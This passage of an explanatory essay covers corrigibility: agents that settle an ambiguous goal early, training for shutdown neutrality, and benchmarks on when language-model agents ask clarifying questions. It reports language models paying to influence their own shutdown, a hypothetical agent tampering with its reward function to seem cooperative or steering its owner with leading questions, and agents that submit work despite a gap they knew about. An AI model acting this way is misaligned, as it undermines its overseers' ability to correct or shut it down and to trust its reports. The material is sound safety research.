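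The third agent ends up with the right goal because the user stands on its direct route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to make the detour. A household robot of this kind would behave like the compensated one, scrubbing until its owner spoke and then doing as she asked. It would never phone her and would have no reason to flip a coin.

Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it. A designer may make this choice without noticing. They cite work suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA may take them into account. (SARSA is a related method that estimates the value of what the agent will actually do next, where Q-learning uses the best thing it could do.)

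Their results also rest on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

They suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process and ignore the possibility that someone might later alter that process. It would then want to learn what its owner wants, but wouldn't resist if she replaced the process with a fixed goal. This seems the best answer so far to the case of the owner who remembers her guests, but it is only partial, because the robot would let her intervene but have no reason to keep the means of intervention in working order.

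### Making the wait cheaper

Instead of changing how the robot learns or scores, a designer can reduce what it loses by waiting. If the wait lasts d hours and the robot's best work in the meantime is worth s an hour, compared with 1 for the right task, then flipping the coin gains it

d × (1 − s).

A designer can raise s by giving the robot work that is useful under every candidate goal, or lower d by getting a faster answer. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with uninfluenceable learning may plan for several possible reward functions, which may make them more careful about side effects. Such a robot would look for work like scrubbing without being told to, and would try not to use up the eggs.

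But the gain reaches zero only if the owner answers immediately or the robot loses nothing while it waits. Otherwise, the robot must also lose something by flipping its switch. Suppose it needs six minutes to reach the switch and loses 0.1 by doing so. It will then wait for an answer that takes up to 12 minutes if it can only guess in the meantime, or up to 15 minutes if it can scrub.

A shorter wait also does little to reduce the harm of a flip. If the owner needs only 12 minutes and flipping is free, the robot gains just 0.1 by flipping, but that is enough to make it flip, and its day's work is then worth 4 to her instead of 7.9. Shortening the wait therefore works best alongside a learning process that a coin flip can't settle.

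Less discounting helps with some kinds of work and not with others. If the robot has a single job to do, such as cooking one dinner or cleaning one room, it can do the job after its owner answers. Waiting an hour then costs it 10% of the job's value with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, 1% with 0.99, and nothing without discounting. In the eight-hour day, however, an hour spent on the wrong task is lost for good, and the gain from flipping is 0.5 whatever the discount factor. A robot that doesn't discount would also be equally willing to cook tonight's dinner next week. (The figures in these examples are invented.)

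Armstrong and O'Rourke also prove that if an agent can't influence the probability of an event, and receives a fixed reward whenever it happens, the agent behaves as if it believed the event was impossible. A designer could choose the event "the owner takes more than a minute to answer", and the robot would then see no disadvantage in waiting. But after a minute without an answer, its reward would be fixed whatever it did, so it would have no reason to do housework or avoid breaking the dishes. The theorem wouldn't apply if the robot could phone her, because a call would change how long she took to answer.

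### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

The designs above are mostly theoretical. Thornley and colleagues have trained agents to be neutral about one kind of timing, that of their own shutdown. They want an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete run that ends in shutdown. They count an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

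The agents move around small grids and collect coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Each agent plays a series of 64 runs in the same grid, and its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, i is the present run's position in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Thornley and colleagues set λ at 0.9. Suppose an agent has played four runs, three long and one short. On its fifth, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses a long run and by about 1.11 if it chooses a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't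 deliberately alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

The neutrality score measures how random the agent's choice of length was, on a scale from 0 to 1 in this grid, and the usefulness score measures the share of available coins it collected in a run of the chosen length. Ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.99 and 0.90. The training doesn't require the two lengths to offer equal rewards. In another grid, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

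*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks, including the language models Qwen and Llama. It then tested the language models in a new setting, where a model could pay to influence when its shutdown happened. Before training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

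Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this neutrality makes agents perform worse. Usefulness compares an agent only with others whose run is the same length, so an agent can score perfectly and still collect fewer coins than one that always presses the button. In the main example, a fully neutral agent collects 2.5 on average, against 3 for one that always takes the long run. Even if pressing the button gave access to coins worth 1,000, the neutral agent would forgo them half the time. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. This argument leaves out how not paying affects his chance of going to jail.

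Thornley and colleagues say their method demands little extra, by which they mean that training takes about as many runs as usual. Thorstad counts coins instead, and that measure seems more relevant to somebody whose task needs a long run. Thornley and colleagues would reply that an agent in the real world rarely chooses the exact length of its run, only the odds of different lengths. They argue that a neutral agent won't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because it won't give anything up to shift those odds in either direction. Even so, such an agent wouldn't make even a small sacrifice to stay switched on long enough to finish a valuable job.

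This neutrality doesn't remove the reason to settle a goal early. Flipping the coin and waiting for the owner both lead to an eight-hour day, and the agent can still have preferences between runs of equal length, so it can prefer flipping, which scores 8, to waiting, which scores 7.5. Thornley and colleagues want their agents to prefer finishing tasks sooner, and a designer can arrange this through ordinary discounting. The neutrality would help after the flip, because a robot that had settled on the wrong task would have no reason to stop its owner from switching it off.

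A designer could adapt the training by grouping runs according to when the robot's goal becomes settled, rather than by how long they last. This is a thought experiment, which Thornley and colleagues didn't test. Given a free choice between flipping now and waiting an hour, the robot would do each half the time, and its day's work would be worth 5.75 to the owner on average, compared with 7.5 if it always waited. Like the compensated robot, it would no longer give up anything to settle its goal early, but it would also have lost the incentive to learn, so it wouldn't give up anything for a phone call.

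### An owner who has not decided

Counterfactual learning depends on a fact about what the owner would have said. If she hasn't decided, there may not be one, and the formula gives strange results if a designer models her that way. Suppose there is only one environment, and her choice is a chance event that happens when she opens the door. Under the default she would say "tidy" half the time, so P(T | μ) is one half. The robot can't learn anything more about which environment it is in, so its goal stays an even mixture even after she has said "tidy".

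The designer can avoid this pressure by assuming two environments, one where she was always going to say "tidy" and one where she was always going to say "cook". The robot would still see the same things with the same probabilities, but now her answer determines the goal. But this assumes that her answer is already a fact about her before she has thought about the question.

Commenters under Armstrong's 2017 post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagreed about this. One held that a person's values are already implicit in the algorithm her brain runs, but admitted that the same algorithm could be interpreted as pursuing different goals. The commenter argued that some interpretations are more natural than others, and that a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, should pick out the ones that people would accept as correct. Otherwise, the commenter said, it would be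 unclear why the idea of values means anything.

Later work by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann makes this harder to accept. In their 2018 paper, as FHI (the Future of Humanity Institute) describes it, they study how much harder it is for a machine to learn people's values if it has to learn their biases at the same time. This is difficult because any behaviour fits any set of values, given suitable biases. A woman who tidies every evening may like tidiness and act sensibly, or she may hate tidiness and always do the opposite of what she wants. The second description is hardly more complicated than the first, so a designer can't rule it out by simplicity alone and has to assume something about how rational people are.

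The commenter on the other side argued that a person's "ambitious" values about the long-run future can't have caused her earlier behaviour. The brain's algorithm comes before both the behaviour and the values, but the values become coherent only at the end of a process of reflection. Methods that infer values from behaviour assume that the values caused it. The commenter also doubted that learning ambitious values would save any work. It would take a process of reflection that people trusted to form their values, and they could ask that same process what the machine should do.

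Armstrong replied that he distinguished "narrow" from ambitious values by how much the result of learning them varies across hypothetical situations. Learning a narrow value, such as whether someone is having a nice time, gives the same result in many situations, while the result of learning an ambitious value depends much more on the details of the situation.

His reply gives a designer a practical test. If the owner would say "tidy" whether the robot phoned at nine, left a note or waited at the door, then all reasonable defaults lead to the same answer, and it hardly matters whether her preference existed beforehand. But if her answer would depend on how the robot asked, say "tidy" on the phone and "cook" at the door, then whoever chooses the default also chooses the goal, and neither the robot nor the owner can influence that choice.

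Suppose that after an hour's thought she would be equally likely to favour either task, and that an immediate answer would match this later view with probability q. Judged by her later view, a day's work is worth 8q if she follows the immediate answer, 4 if she follows a coin toss, and 7.5 if she waits the hour. The immediate answer is better than the coin toss if q is above one half, but better than waiting only if q is above about 94%.

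If q is one half, her hasty answer predicts her later view no better than the coin does, and it may be worse because the robot can influence it. Suppose an hour of cooking earns the robot 2 when cooking is the goal, and a leading question would make an undecided person say "cook" nine times out of ten. If her answer counts as final in the learning process, the robot expects 15.2 from asking the leading question and 12 from a fair coin. A designer worried only about steering would prefer the coin.

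But the hasty answer has her authority behind it, unlike the coin toss. If reflection creates values, she may form hers partly by making a choice and living with it, and a robot that has already settled the question takes that choice away from her. If she doesn't mind either way, she can tell the robot to toss a coin, and the result then counts as her instruction. Until she says so, a robot that can scrub the kitchen loses only 0.4 an hour by leaving the question open.

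## Do today's language-model agents guess or ask?

The household robot's designers wrote its learning process, so they can check whether a coin flip would settle its goal. Nobody can extract a comparable rule from a language-model agent, which uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, searching files or using websites. The agent must infer what the user wants from an instruction that may be unclear, and researchers can mostly only observe whether it asks for clarification.

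Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete "the old branch" of a project that has several old branches. If the agent deletes one, it has acted on a guess about the user's goal. This resembles early settlement, but it doesn't show that the agent weighed its uncertainty and preferred to end it. The agent may not have noticed the others, or it may have noticed them and made a reasonable guess. Training may also have left it with a habit of finishing whatever it starts.

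A sensible guesser and an agent that settles its goal arbitrarily would both guess more readily when answers are slow, but only the sensible guesser would still have a use for the answer afterwards.

### What a guess can settle during training

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model can't change the reward model that scores it. But it may still be unsure what a user meant, and the grading then affects whether it learns to guess or ask. Suppose an instruction has two equally likely readings (the figures here are invented). A grader who sees only the instruction and the reply might give 1 to a good reply on either reading and 0.3 to a question, because a question leaves the user with nothing yet. The guess scores higher, but it is worth only 0.5 on average to a user who had one reading in mind, while a question followed by the right reply might be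 worth 0.9. This grader accepts a guess in place of the user's answer, much as the robot's learning process treated the coin. The language model can be affected without weighing these scores, because training strengthens whichever replies score well.

Learning what people want and acting on it also overlap across training rounds and within long tasks. Developers collect feedback on a model's replies and fit a new reward model to it, so the replies in one round affect the rewards in the next. In a long task, an agent learns what the user wants from files, error messages and answers as it works, and its early actions affect which of these it sees.

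### How often agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 problems reported by users of open-source software. GPT-4o cut most of the detail from each report, and another copy of GPT-4o played a user who knew the full version. The models almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention doing so. Requiring them to ask improved performance by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports.

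In a second test, each agent received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. When its instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the instructions called questions critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at this kind of programming, never asked under any wording. Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged to ask, did so on more than 90% of the reports, whether or not anything was missing.

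*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from existing test tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows how often three models asked, and how their success rates changed when they had the tool. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Online tools: attempts with a question | Online tools: success | Coding: attempts with a question | Coding: success |
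|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

It was sometimes sensible for agents not to ask questions on coding tasks, because they could reliably work out the missing information in 35 of the 100, compared with 20 of the 100 tasks with online tools.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tried to rule out lucky guesses. Each of their 300 tasks is missing three to five details, and an agent must fill in all of them to pass. It usually discovers what is missing only as it works, and it can't find the details by searching. When given these details at the start, four leading models passed 86–91% of the database tasks, but only 5–39% when they had to ask. In software engineering, the pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.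 On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing details and GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%.

Newer models also ask rarely. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 74 web-browser tasks, and simulated users of different ages and backgrounds reworded each request. The agents met 44% of the requirements on average, down from 69% without the rewording. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked in more than 5% of runs.

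Agents are especially unlikely to ask about restrictions that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, in 20,160 runs. When a request left out the goal, success fell from 77% to 13%. Answering the questions the agents asked would have raised it to an estimated 37%. When a request left out a restriction, such as which data the agent may use, the agents finished as often as with a complete request, but no run both finished the task and respected the restriction. Answering their questions would have raised success to only an estimated 3%.

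### Do agents weigh the cost of a mistake?

An agent that weighs its uncertainty about the user's goal should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each task's instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Everything else about the task stayed the same.

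When the instruction named the target, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 9% when the description of the target was vaguest. Agents asked more as the target became less clear, but they acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

This is hard to reconcile with an agent that weighs the value of an answer against the downside of waiting. A simpler explanation, suggested by Ji and colleagues, is that the agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is unclear (which of these branches?) but not when the command is dangerous. Their test had only two levels of stakes, though, and two of the three models were small.

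How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives it context and carries out its commands. Ji and colleagues found that the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 32% of runs in one harness and 11% in another. Huang and colleagues found a rate of 27% in one harness and 9–11% in three others. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain a model is, since changing the harness can triple it while the instruction stays the same.

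Agents also don't always ask when they notice a gap. Trinh and colleagues sorted more than 3,600 failures by type. In 45% of those they classed under alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) found similar behaviour in agents that search the literature and write reports. These agents often missed the gaps in a vague question, and when they did notice one, they often carried on without asking. Their searches then relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training.

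In these studies, agents come closest to settling their uncertainty arbitrarily when they submit work despite a known gap, but a trained habit of finishing would produce the same behaviour. The guesses also differ from coin flips, because a guess based on what people usually mean carries some information about this user, even if it goes badly wrong when the user wants something unusual.

### How rewards make questions expensive

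Zhang (2024) suggests in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that the habit of not asking comes from how people label training data. Labellers compare replies by looking only at the conversation so far, before a clarifying question has produced anything useful. Zhang instead simulated the next turns and preferred a question when it led to answers that suited each possible meaning. This improved the F1 score by 5%. F1 combines how many of the right answers a system gives with how many of its answers are right.

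Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built the same idea into the reward. If t is the conversation up to and including a reply, and f is a possible continuation with a simulated user whose goal is g, the reward for the reply is

E[S(t, f, g)].

E averages over the possible continuations. S scores the whole conversation by adding success at the user's goal to a rating of how interactive the conversation was, and subtracting a penalty for length. The simulated user's goal doesn't change, so the model can't earn the reward for success by deciding for itself what the user meant.

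In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply makes several assumptions and supplies code, and another asks about the options. Grading only the immediate reply favours the code, but the reward that accounts for later turns favours the question.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on coding conversations and then tested it on a different kind of question. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The direct reward for interactivity may be partly responsible.

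Trinh and colleagues rewarded the model directly for its questions. It gained 0.3 for each question that hit a real gap and lost 0.1 for each that didn't, and at the end it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Asking a question therefore increases the expected reward if the question has more than a one in four chance of hitting a gap, even without the final reward. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa.

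A reward can also penalise questions for the effort they take the user to answer. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) subtracts 0.1 for each question that takes moderate effort and 0.5 for each one that takes a lot. If finishing the task earns 1, a high-effort question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used rewards to train a model to ask questions about software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's success with 41% fewer questions.

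Rewarding good questions does little for a model that never asks any. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the information that each question gains, but that reward doesn't apply to practice runs in which the model asks nothing. The method therefore adds a second term that depends on whether the model asked and whether the request was ambiguous. A model that asks as little as Qwen 3 Coder would probably need something similar. *CLEAT* (2026) uses another training method and reports a model that asks for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judges whether to ask 84% of the time.

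### When guessing is the better choice

People don't want an assistant that always asks. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with added instructions to ask questions, or a trained version. People who used the trained version took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. The model instructed to ask questions was the slowest, and one user complained that it kept repeating its questions.

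Frequent requests can also make users' answers less informative. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of requests for permission. If people approve almost everything out of fatigue, their approval is weak evidence of what they want.

Guessing makes sense when the user can easily correct the result, as with a draft they can send back, but not when the agent might delete a branch. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that compares asking now with acting and letting the user correct it. On a set of ambiguous questions, it needed two to four questions and corrections in total. A rule that asked whenever the model was uncertain enough reached 12, and its answers were less accurate.

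Agents also need to ask the right questions. In the browser tasks, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Li and colleagues found that forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the performance it had lost.

How much an answer helps also depends on when the agent gets it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a task. On short tasks with online tools where the goal was unclear, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time. This fell to 50% when they learned it three-tenths of the way through and to 39% at seven-tenths, about the same as the 40% when they never learned it. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer.

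Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask questions on a set of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first questions 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. If the missing information is the goal, a question halfway through may come too late to be worth the interruption.

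### Varying the delay

The theory of early settlement is about waiting, so the obvious test is to vary how long the human takes to answer while keeping the ambiguity fixed. Pu and colleagues came close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a very busy one. But the first set of instructions also prohibited guessing, and the second allowed interruptions only to avoid a factual error, so the model may simply have been following instructions. Gulati and colleagues varied when the answer arrived, but they switched off the tool for asking in those runs, so they measured the value of a late answer but not whether an agent would wait for one.

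A cleaner experiment, which none of these researchers ran, could give an agent enough time to convert 80 files into one of two formats. The instruction would say that the user has chosen a format, that either is equally likely, and that a message naming it will arrive after d files. Opening the message takes as long as converting one file. The agent can't redo any file, but each counts separately, so early mistakes don't reduce the value of later files. Only d changes from run to run.

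A reasonable agent would guess a format, start work and open the message when it arrives. Suppose there is time for n more files at that point. Opening the message makes the remaining work worth n − 1, while carrying on with the guess makes it worth n/2 on average, so it should open the message if n is more than 2. An agent that has settled its goal would leave the message unopened even with 60 files to go. (An agent that overlooked the ambiguity would do the same, which is why the instruction has to state it openly.)

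To rule out a habit of finishing, the researchers would need to train two copies of one model in a second step. Both copies have a tool that picks a format at random and takes as long to use as converting one file. The first copy earns a reward of 1 for each file in the format the user chose. The second earns 1 for each file in whichever format appears first in the task's log, whether it came from the user's message or the tool.

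When d is 20, guessing and then opening the message scores 69 on average for either copy. Using the tool at once and sticking to its choice scores 79 for the second copy but only 39.5 for the first. In general, the second copy gains d/2 by using the tool. If the theory applies to language models, the first copy should learn to open the message and the second should learn to use the tool, more readily as the delay grows. This would replicate in a language model what the gridworld experiment found in a simple learner. If both copies ignored the tool and left the message unopened, habit would be the more likely explanation.

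The researchers could then give the second copy new tasks in which only the user's answer counts, and tell it so. If it went back to reading messages, it would have learned to exploit one grading rule. If it kept using the tool, training would have given it a tendency to settle its goal even when doing so no longer improves its grade.
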